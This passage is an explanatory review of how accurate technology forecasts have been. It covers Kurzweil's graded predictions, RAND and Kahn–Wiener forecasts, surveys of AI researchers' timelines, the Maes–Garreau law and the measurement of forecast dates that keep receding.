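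Grading a claim as a whole penalises detail. If Kurzweil had mentioned only thin books, he would have been completely right but told his readers less. Grading each clause separately, however, can reward padding. Kurzweil forecast "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, with sensors that would guide cars, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two statements, the first false and the second trivially true, so the forecast scores 50% even though its only substantive claim was wrong.

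Luu's strict grading is reasonable for someone deciding what to build or invest in, who needs to know whether the whole forecast will come true on time, but a half-right forecast is still useful for a general picture of the future. For most purposes Armstrong's results are the best guide, since the graders had no stake in the outcome and the rules were public. They suggest that Kurzweil was right a little under half the time over ten years and about a quarter of the time over twenty.

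Armstrong argued that even 30% was much better than chance, because Kurzweil made specific claims about a wide range of subjects rather than answering yes-or-no questions. That is fair, but nobody has a good estimate of how many such claims would come true by chance. Some of the statements were also easy to get right, since even "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true under Armstrong's rules.

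### Did the software forecasts do better?

In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had predicted software much more accurately. The table below tests this on a dozen forecasts, including several that have come closer to being true since Armstrong's volunteers finished their assessment.

| Field | Forecast | In the year given | December 2026 |
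|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Phones commonly translate speech between many languages (2009) | False | True |
| Software | People create most text by dictation (2009) | False | False |
| Software | People talk to software assistants instead of using keyboards (2019) | False | Partly true |
| Software | People begin to have deep relationships with artificial personalities (2019) | Doubtful | True |
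| Software | Computers make their own art and music (2019) | Doubtful | True |
| Devices | Glasses and contact lenses project images into the eye (2019) | False | Partly true |
| Devices | Virtual reality includes a convincing sense of touch (2019) | False | False |
| Devices | Paper books are almost obsolete (2019) | False | False |
| Devices | Most chips are made of carbon nanotubes (2019) | False | False |
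| Medicine | Walking machines let paraplegic people climb stairs (2009) | False | True for a few people |
| Medicine | Life expectancy is over 100 (2019) | False | False |
| Nanotechnology | Engineers have demonstrated autonomous nanomachines (2009) | False | False |

Twelve examples are too few to prove a rule, but they support the reader's observation, and the difference between the software forecasts and the others has grown since 2020. Three of the five software forecasts have now come true, and a fourth has partly come true. Of the other seven, only the forecast of walking machines has come true, and few people use them.

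Kurzweil's forecasts about computing speed were also more accurate than his forecasts about the form computers would take. He expected a $1,000 computer to do about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and a home computer with a good graphics card could do that, at least in bursts of simple arithmetic. He extrapolated trends in speed and price, which gave him no way to tell whether people would want computers built into jewelry such as earrings.

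Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality did particularly badly. Armstrong's 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 2019 statements, all of which they marked false. All five concerned virtual meetings, three-dimensional phone calls or artificial touch. Kurzweil had overestimated how convincing virtual reality would become, and that one mistake led to at least five false forecasts.

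Kurzweil's medical forecasts also started from wrong figures. He expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, but the blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) gives the American figure as 78.9 years. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, but Luu puts the true rate at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

In 2001, Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than one year per year by 2011. By 2016, he had postponed that date by 18 years, to 2029.

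The two statements about 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate were that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Neither was really about technology. The few forecasts that Luu judged correct were similarly undramatic, such as continued economic growth and the wider use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading when Kurzweil wrote. Kurzweil may well deserve credit for these forecasts, but they don't show that his theory of accelerating progress worked.

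### What has come true since

Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 a "translating telephone" would let someone speak English while a friend heard Japanese. In 2010 he defended the forecast by pointing to new phone apps that translated spoken phrases, including one between Spanish and English. These were useful to travellers but could not translate an ordinary phone call. In January 2024, about 15 years later than forecast, Samsung launched a phone that translated calls in both directions as people spoke, and other companies followed.

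Conversational assistants have also improved greatly since 2019, when programs such as Siri and Alexa mostly handled short requests, like setting a timer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have become used to discussing almost anything with a computer in ordinary language. But Kurzweil expected speech and gestures to replace the keyboard, and most users still type.

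Kurzweil's forecast that people would have relationships with artificial personalities looked fanciful in 1999. By 2019 the companion app Replika had devoted users, so a generous grader could have accepted the forecast then. Much stronger evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Many users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Kurzweil also expected computers to produce original art and music. Programs that make pictures and songs from a written request became popular between 2022 and 2024.

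Kurzweil also forecast that in 2009 unmanned, intelligent aircraft would dominate warfare, many of them no bigger than small birds. He thought the American drone campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan had already proved him right, although drones were a small part of those wars. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, but most of them were larger than small birds and had human pilots.

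### Late or wrong?

Kurzweil has argued that a delay of a few years should hardly count against him. In his film *The Singularity is Near*, an artificial character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kurzweil loses his bet with Kapor, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct. He says his critics usually think his predictions are off by decades or centuries, or will never come true.

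This is a good argument against someone who says the technology will never arrive, but a weaker one for relying on Kurzweil's dates. Kurzweil himself recognizes that timing matters, because he began studying trends after noticing that most inventions fail by arriving before or after the market is ready. IEEE Spectrum replies that a business that had counted on widespread speech translation by 2009 could have been in trouble.

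Some of his forecasts were measurably late. He expected supercomputers to reach 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. The fastest machine at the end of that year ran at roughly a tenth of that speed, and an IBM machine reached the target in 2012. He also expected a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason–Dixon line to be worth more than a trillion dollars by 2009. Amazon, in Seattle, briefly passed that mark in September 2018.

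After the 2019 results, readers on LessWrong discussed whether Kurzweil was always about ten years early or whether everything took twice as long as he expected. One reader gave the first idea a probability of 15% and the second 25%. Under either idea, his ten-year forecasts from 1999 should have come true by about 2019, but many did not. Telephone translation took about 25 years, and intelligent roads, mass dictation and autonomous nanomachines have not arrived after 27, so no single correction will make his dates reliable.

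Most of Kurzweil's forecasts will stay true once they come true. His score will therefore tend to rise as people regrade the same list over time, even if he had no skill in predicting when things would happen.

Other forecasts were wrong about more than timing. Kurzweil predicted continuous economic expansion in the ten years to 2009, but the United States had two recessions in that period, the second its worst since the 1930s. He also expected sensors built into highways to guide self-driving cars, but the robotaxis that now carry passengers in several cities use onboard sensors and computers on ordinary roads.

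Kurzweil's forecast that most meetings in 2019 would bring together people in different places is harder to classify. It was false in 2019, but a pandemic made it true for many office workers a few months later. Many of them have since gone back to meeting in person. Kurzweil misjudged people's preferences rather than the technology, which one reader pointed out had already been good enough for about ten years.

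### How Kurzweil compares in Luu's study

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a larger study of which forecasting methods work. To avoid choosing people with a result in mind, Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose forecasts were old enough to check. All of them did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's forecasts were too vague to grade, and the few checkable forecasts by Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill were wrong.

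Dixon correctly forecast that people would back up their files online, but his reasoning was poor. He thought a computer's contents would otherwise fill thousands of floppy disks, although larger portable disks were already common.

Luu had no successful futurists to study, so he added some people remembered for good forecasts. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine 2004 forecasts right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and other executives foresaw how the web browser could threaten Windows, but the memos gave too few dates to be scored.

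Luu concluded that good forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything and were too sure that exponential trends would continue. One of Luu's main examples of poor forecasting is Kurzweil's treatment of computer chips. Around 2000, university courses already taught that chipmakers would soon struggle to keep raising processor speeds, but Kurzweil drew a curve through past data and expected growth to accelerate. The price of computing has since fallen more slowly than he forecast.

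Luu's comparison between good and bad forecasters is less convincing than the grades. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, and they had easier tasks. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead in his own industry. Caplan usually bet against other people's extreme claims, which is a good way to win bets but would never have led anyone to predict the web. He was also lucky at least once. He bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

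Kurzweil's forecasts weren't always accurate, even for technology he knew well. He had founded companies that developed speech recognition, and few people in 1999 knew more about it. Yet he forecast that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation, and in 2026 they still type most of it.

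## Were other forecasters of the time any better?

Other forecasters mostly made the same mistakes as Kurzweil, so his don't reflect especially badly on transhumanists as a group. Military strategists and panels of scientists also got fewer than half of their long-range technology forecasts right, and the strategists, like Kurzweil, did best on computers. The comparison is harder for AI because researchers in the field gave very few dates in the 1990s. Thousands of them have answered surveys since 2016, and the dates they typically gave now look too late.

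### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45% had an average grade of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

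The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials and aerospace. Albright argues that by 1967 computing had already been getting steadily more capable and less expensive, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

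The transhumanists also did well on computing and badly on medicine, materials and space. Kahn and Wiener made the same kinds of errors a generation earlier, so transhumanist beliefs can't fully explain them.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. His evidence is a second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so everything on the main list had to be more likely than that.

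Someone who gives 100 events a 92% chance each and sees 45 of them happen gets an average penalty of about 0.47 under the squared scoring rule. Answering 50% every time would have reduced the penalty to 0.25. But Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so there is no way to tell how hard they were to predict.

The RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, had already tried a more systematic approach. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, so that a persuasive speaker can't sway the others. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, half of them RAND staff or consultants. Each of six panels received four questionnaires, about two months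 apart.

| Event | RAND's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1969 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 2000, in French infants with an immune disorder |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station yet |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet |
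| People on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 1988 |
| World population of 8 billion | 2100 | 2022 |

Most of the dates for technologies are medians of the years by which each expert gave the event an even chance of happening. The experts expected most of these technologies too early and population growth too late. Bauman (2020) puts the population error at about 80 years in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own short look back.

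RAND's automation panel also expected AI too early. It expected a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer included "high-IQ machines" in their summary of the world in 2000, but no program that year could have understood the test questions.

The dates also depended heavily on wording. The panel's median date for the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality was 2050 in the second questionnaire, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between questionnaires, and thought the experts had been interpreting it differently. The five specialists whom *Wired* polled about nanotechnology in 1995 had the same problem, and they did not receive a second questionnaire.

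### Did the method matter?

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) analysed 423 forecasts from 16 documents, including the RAND report and Kahn and Wiener's book. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and came mostly from governments, the United Nations and research institutes. A forecast with a single date counted as a success if it was off by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so one made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Overall, 36% of the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology.

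| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% |
| Extending trends without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess, for comparison | – | 21% |

These results fit the transhumanist record quite well. Moravec and the others who forecast dates for computing power extended a numerical trend, and most of their dates were right. Drexler had no trend to extend for assemblers, so he estimated how long each stage of the work would take, which is a form of expert opinion.

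However, the evidence against experts is weaker than it looks in the table, because nearly all the forecasts in that row come from the RAND report. RAND's experts considered telepathy and control of gravity, while one of the trend documents forecast the growth of cities. The difference in results may be due to the questions as much as the method.

Two of Mullins's other conclusions are doubtful. The first is that every method beat a random guess. Expert opinion actually scored lower than a random guess, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance. The second is that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. That calculation uses only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, because nobody can measure an error in years for an event that hasn't. It would leave out a forecast of the assembler, so the finding doesn't show that transhumanists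 were unusually prone to early dates.

Mullins's 30% rule is more generous than the standard used so far in this reference. It gives the 1990s forecasts the following deadlines.

| Forecast | Date given | Allowed under the 30% rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992: large-scale molecular manufacturing | About 2007 | 2002–2012 | Failed |
| Drexler, 1995: assembler | 2015 | 2009–2021 | Failed |
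| Brenner, 1995: assembler | 2025 | 2016–2034 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998: knowing enough about how the brain learns | 2012 | 2008–2016 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: singularity | About 2025 | 2016–2034 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI | 2029 | 2020–2038 | Open |

Drexler's dates fail even under this rule. Yudkowsky's date for the singularity has passed, but the rule extends it by about eight years. The rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts, which may be why Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten years ahead.

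Science fiction writers offer another comparison. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, described how he had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and grade the long-range forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous forecasts, Asimov and Clarke were each right a little under half the time, and Heinlein about a quarter of the time.

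Asimov's and Clarke's forecasts scored about as well as Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 did when Armstrong's volunteers graded them, and Heinlein's scored clearly worse. All three scored well above the 10% or less that several professional futurists received under Luu's strict grading, though the graders' different standards probably explain much of that gap. Karnofsky chose the three for their fame as novelists, which at least avoids choosing people for their successful forecasts. But the novelists rarely gave probabilities, and Arb had to judge how difficult each forecast had been after learning the outcome. The study supports the claim that people who speculate about the distant future can be right fairly often, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict when a particular invention will arrive.

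### What AI researchers expected

The founders of AI were at least as optimistic as the transhumanists. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

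In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because the early forecasts had failed publicly. The last survey before then, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human.

| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Latest date implied |
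|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | None |

More than half of them were therefore too early. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. The Extropians and their friends published their dates during this gap, so there is no contemporary survey of AI researchers to compare them with.

The researchers gave no dates that could be proved wrong, so their silence doesn't show that they had better judgement. John McCarthy, who had taught Moravec, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". That range doesn't end until 2477, so it hardly helps anyone making plans. Vinge took a real risk of being wrong by giving a window of 25 years, but his forecast was much more useful.

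The groups also overlapped. Moravec and Minsky were AI researchers themselves, so some of the "transhumanist" forecasts came from inside the field.

Large surveys began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second was about when machines will be able to do every occupation. The LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each.

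| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Although the organisers had also widened their invitations from two publication venues to six, a shift that large probably reflects a real change in respondents' views.

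The gap between the columns is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Researchers asked about "tasks" evidently picture something easier than those asked about "occupations". The wording changes the answer by about seventy years or more, far more than the answers changed between surveys, so neither median deserves much weight as a precise date.

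The surveys are still much better evidence of what the field thinks than a collection of quotations. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that the organisers wrote to every author they could reach from the chosen venues, did not disclose the topic in the invitation, and paid people to take part. In 2023, 15% of those invited responded. This response rate leaves room for bias, but less than when forecasters volunteer.

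### People who volunteer a date

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys, found that people who volunteer public predictions expect human-level AI sooner than people chosen for surveys do. The group warns in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that a collection of public statements is therefore probably biased towards early dates.

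AI Impacts also compared the people within one such collection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had commissioned. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts them into researchers working specifically on general AI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. For each person, AI Impacts worked out the first year in which they thought human-level AI more likely than not.

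The general-AI researchers expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. The predictions of the most optimistic members of each group were only about five years apart, but those of the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. Both groups included people who expected it soon, so the difference came mostly from the sceptics among the other AI researchers. Futurists were about as optimistic as the general-AI researchers, and people outside all three groups were the most pessimistic.

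The most likely explanation is self-selection. In 2000, few people who thought general AI was a century away would have made a career of it or joined the Extropians. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, but they could still have been right, since people may also choose a field because they have noticed something others have missed.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives 2037 as the median predicted year. It also finds that people writing before 2000 expected to wait about as long as those writing after, so as a group, forecasters moved their predicted dates later as time passed. But the collection is small, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from the earliest AI scientists, the 1990s futurists and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

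### Which group looks closer now?

The cautious researchers were right about every date that has passed. For the dates still ahead, the transhumanists now look closer.

Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029, while the 2016 survey's forecast was 2061. Kurzweil will have been closer than the 2016 survey if human-level AI arrives before 2045, and closer than the 2023 survey if it arrives before 2038. At the speed AI was improving in late 2026, human-level AI will probably arrive before 2038, though poor reliability could still delay it. Kurzweil also made his forecast 17 years before the 2016 survey, when there was much less evidence to go on.

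Kurzweil and the surveyed researchers were forecasting somewhat different things. The surveys cover every task, including plumbing and surgery, while Kurzweil's main test is a typed conversation. If robots remain far behind conversational AI, both forecasts could be right. Moravec's forecast of robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040 more closely matches the survey question, but it is too early to say whether his forecast or the researchers' will be more accurate.

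A median forecast also allows for earlier or later arrival. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 at 10%, so its arrival in the early 2030s would be earlier than they expected but would not make their forecast unreasonable.

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would master particular skills. The typical researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, by about 2050. No robot met the laundry standard by 2022, but by the end of 2025 an AI system had solved all twelve of that year's Putnam problems, about 25 years earlier than expected. The researchers had underestimated how hard manual skills would be for machines compared with mathematics. Moravec's timetable for robots, which put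 reasoning last, had the same error.

### Possible, but when?

Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record* gives his impressions from reading many old forecasts. He thinks educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists judge this far better, provided they respect known physics, but they often expect things too soon. They are no better than anyone else at predicting social consequences or which inventions people will want to buy.

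Nanotechnology fits the part about dates well, since every predicted date for an assembler that has passed was too early. The evidence on feasibility is incomplete. Many of the chemists who saw Drexler's papers in 1990 laughed at them. Experiments have since shown that a machine can place carbon where its operators want it, but nobody has demonstrated the most important claim, that an assembler can build another assembler.

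AI supports the part about feasibility more strongly. Muehlhauser points out that in 1955 very few intellectuals outside a small circle that included Turing and Good thought general machine intelligence was possible. By 2026 machines could do a large share of skilled mental work. The rule about dates may not always work for AI, though. It holds for Good, the 1972 survey and the transhumanist dates that have passed, but anyone who used it in 2016 to push Kurzweil's date of 2029 back by several decades would probably have made the forecast worse.

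The comparison also favours futurists for a reason unrelated to skill. Futurists who say that a machine is possible are proved right if anyone ever builds it, but they are hardly ever proved wrong unless the idea breaks a law of physics, because failure to build it proves very little. Drexler's supporters can still say in 2026 that the assembler is possible, just as they did in 1986.

Muehlhauser was reporting impressions and said a systematic survey would be better. One commenter replied that most predictions are wrong whoever makes them, citing the airship. People had imagined airships since the 17th century, but the ones eventually built could not capture cities or sink navies as expected. Another commenter thought futurists' worst failures were the things they had not predicted at all, such as home computers and the web. A third pointed to a 1946 short story by Murray Leinster that has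 networked home computers and something like a search engine. However, so much science fiction is in print that a determined reader can find a story to match almost any invention.

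## Which errors recur across the forecasts?

Critics have offered several explanations for why futurists' predicted dates tend to be too early, and some have much better evidence than others. Tests on AI forecasts give little support to the best-known explanation, that forecasters expect a technology to arrive just in time to save their own lives. In nanotechnology and early AI, predicted dates did keep moving later, and forecasters tended to assume that a possible technology must be near. Most of the data come from one small collection of AI forecasts, and the nanotechnology forecasts are too few to analyze statistically.

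### Do forecasters expect rescue before they die?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several male colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading their minds. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates people had publicly predicted for uploading with the years those people would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched in every case. But Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

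Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, collected forecasts of the singularity and proposed a "Maes–Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. This is a weaker claim than Maes's observation that the predicted dates fall near the end of that lifetime. Even so, only about half of Kelly's cases fit the law, although he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

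Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version on AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of these predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the dates were unrelated to the expected death and spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of it, about 18% would fall that close.

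AI Impacts tested the idea another way, using a cleaned-up version of the collection. If people predicted AI for the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones. But it found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. The collection has only 65 forecasts, which is enough to rule out a strong effect but not a weak one.

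Under the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that technologies they hope for will arrive within their own lifetimes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still hold for uploading and the singularity, because these could save a forecaster's life fairly directly, whereas human-level AI could not. The 1990s forecasters are a small test of this idea.

| Forecaster | Born | Expected | Date | Age that year |
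|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-2030 | 1930 | An excellent chance of living forever | 2030 | 100 |
| Vinge | 1944 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 at the latest | 86 |
| Moravec | 1948 | Robots with general human competence | 2040 at the latest | 92 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Singularity | 2045 | 97 |
| Drexler | 1955 | Assembler | 2015 | 60 |
| Yudkowsky | 1979 | Singularity | About 2025 | 46 |

All six forecasters would live to see their predicted dates if they reached 100, as Kelly's version of the law requires. But Yudkowsky, the youngest, expected the singularity twenty years before Kurzweil did. If each forecaster had chosen the year they turned 70, the dates would have ranged from 2000 for FM-2030 to 2049 for Yudkowsky. FM-2030 fits the law perfectly, but he named himself after his predicted date, so he is not typical.

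Wishful thinking may have affected these forecasts in ways this test can't detect. A 30-year-old forecaster has perhaps fifty years left to live, so nearly any forecast that interests the public will fall within their lifetime.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a second suspicion, that people put AI far enough ahead to avoid embarrassment but near enough to seem important. Experts made 62 of the 95 forecasts, and 21 of those (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the 33 forecasts by non-experts, 13 (39%) did the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, a result that Armstrong and colleagues repeated in 2014.

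Armstrong and Sotala (2012) misclassified some people when they compared forecasts by experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the expert forecasts. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and also, it seems, non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered an argument were counted as non-experts, and Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong redid the analysis with people sorted by occupation.

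| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Forecasts differ by the forecaster's occupation. For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts gives a median date of 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers, but these groups have only 13 and 16 people.

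After the correction, forecasters still show a modest preference for dates about twenty years away. Half of the forecasts in the cleaned-up collection looked less than 30 years ahead. If these were spread evenly over the 30 years, about a quarter of all forecasts would fall in the 10-to-25-year range, but Armstrong found 36%.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 forecasts that had already failed with the whole collection. They thought recent forecasts probably had the same faults because the two sets looked alike. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because failed forecasts should have shorter timelines than the rest even if forecasters' habits haven't changed. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, 21 of the ten-year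 forecasts have failed, along with 11 of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts. Ten-year forecasts make up nearly two-thirds of these failures but only a third of all the forecasts.

Forecasts made before and after 2000 had similar time horizons, but AI Impacts found that the six made before 1980 were more optimistic. All six had horizons of less than 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

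### Measuring a receding date

Hal Finney made the same complaint on the Extropians' list on 5 October 1997. He wrote that the singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future" and that AI had been that far away since the 1950s. He thought people could make reasonable guesses about the next ten years but had no real idea what would happen after twenty, so they placed the wonders they predicted safely beyond that point.

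We can test this complaint by comparing two forecasts of the same event. Dividing the number of years the predicted date moved by the number of years between the forecasts gives a slope. A slope of 0 means the date stayed fixed, and a slope of 1 means the event stayed the same number of years away. A slope above 1 means the event got further away, and a negative slope means the date moved earlier.

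| Forecaster | Event | First date | Later date | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Large-scale applications, then an assembler | About 2007 (said in 1992) | 2015 (said in 1995) | 2.7 |
| Good | Intelligence explosion, then an ultraintelligent machine | 1978 (said in 1962) | About 1994 (said in 1970) | 2 |
| Kurzweil | Life expectancy rising a year per year | 2011 (said in 2001) | 2029 (said in 2016) | 1.2 |
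| Moravec | Humanlike competence in a personal computer | About 2028 (said in 1988) | About 2038 (said in 1998) | 1 |
| Drexler and colleagues, then Freitas and Merkle | Molecular manufacturing (midpoints of ranges) | 2006 (said in 1991) | 2019 (said in 2004) | 1 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 (said in 1999) | 2029 (said in 2024) | 0 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | AI that can do every task | 2061 (said in 2016) | 2047 (said in 2023) | −2 |

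Drexler's slope of 8/3 is the steepest and the least reliable, because it comes from only two answers, given three years apart to differently worded questions. Comparing his 1993 forecast of molecule-sized computer parts by about 2015 with his 2015 date for the assembler gives a slope of 0. The slope of 1 for molecular manufacturing is more informative because it covers 13 years, although it compares different people's forecasts. The date kept moving after that. In an article of about 2018, the Foresight Institute discussed a prediction made five years earlier by the science broadcaster James Burke that general-purpose nanofabricators would be in wide use by 2042.

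Kurzweil deserves less credit for sticking to 2029 than it might seem. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling that date one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", but a forecaster who ignored all new evidence would also keep the same date. His forecast for the price of computing is running about 17 years late, and if 2029 depended on that calculation, it should have moved.

The slope also determines how long the wait for an event will be if its forecast date keeps moving at the same rate. An event forecast to be *d* years away, with a slope of *s*, will arrive in *d* / (1 − *s*) years. A slope of one half doubles the forecast wait, and with a slope of 1 or more the event never arrives.

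Finney was replying to a calculation of this kind. Yudkowsky had told the list that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the singularity moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for each year that passed. At that rate, the singularity would arrive in 2008, after 27.5 years instead of 55. He called this "my oddest calculating method yet" but found it strangely compelling. But he had misremembered Moravec's date, which in about 1980 was close to 2000, not 2035. With the right figure, the expected date moved 1.3 years later for each year that passed, so the same method predicts that the singularity will never come.

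Finney judged singularity dates better than he judged progress in computing. In the same message he predicted that computer technology would hit "a big wall" within ten years. The next day he wrote that he did not expect computer performance per dollar to double five times in the following decade. At its average rate of improvement from 1997 to 2025, it would double about seven times in ten years.

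For comparison, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected estimates of when fusion power would arrive from 45 publications and fitted curves to them. Fusion was estimated to be 19.3 years away in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. The slope, meaning the number of years the predicted date moved back per calendar year, was about 1.9 in the first decade, close to 1 in the second and 0 in the third. Some of the publications only repeated the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, which the researchers counted as an estimate. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers a worse record from his 60 years around the field. He recalls that the reactor was said to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty when they were twenty and thirty when they were thirty, which is a slope of 2.

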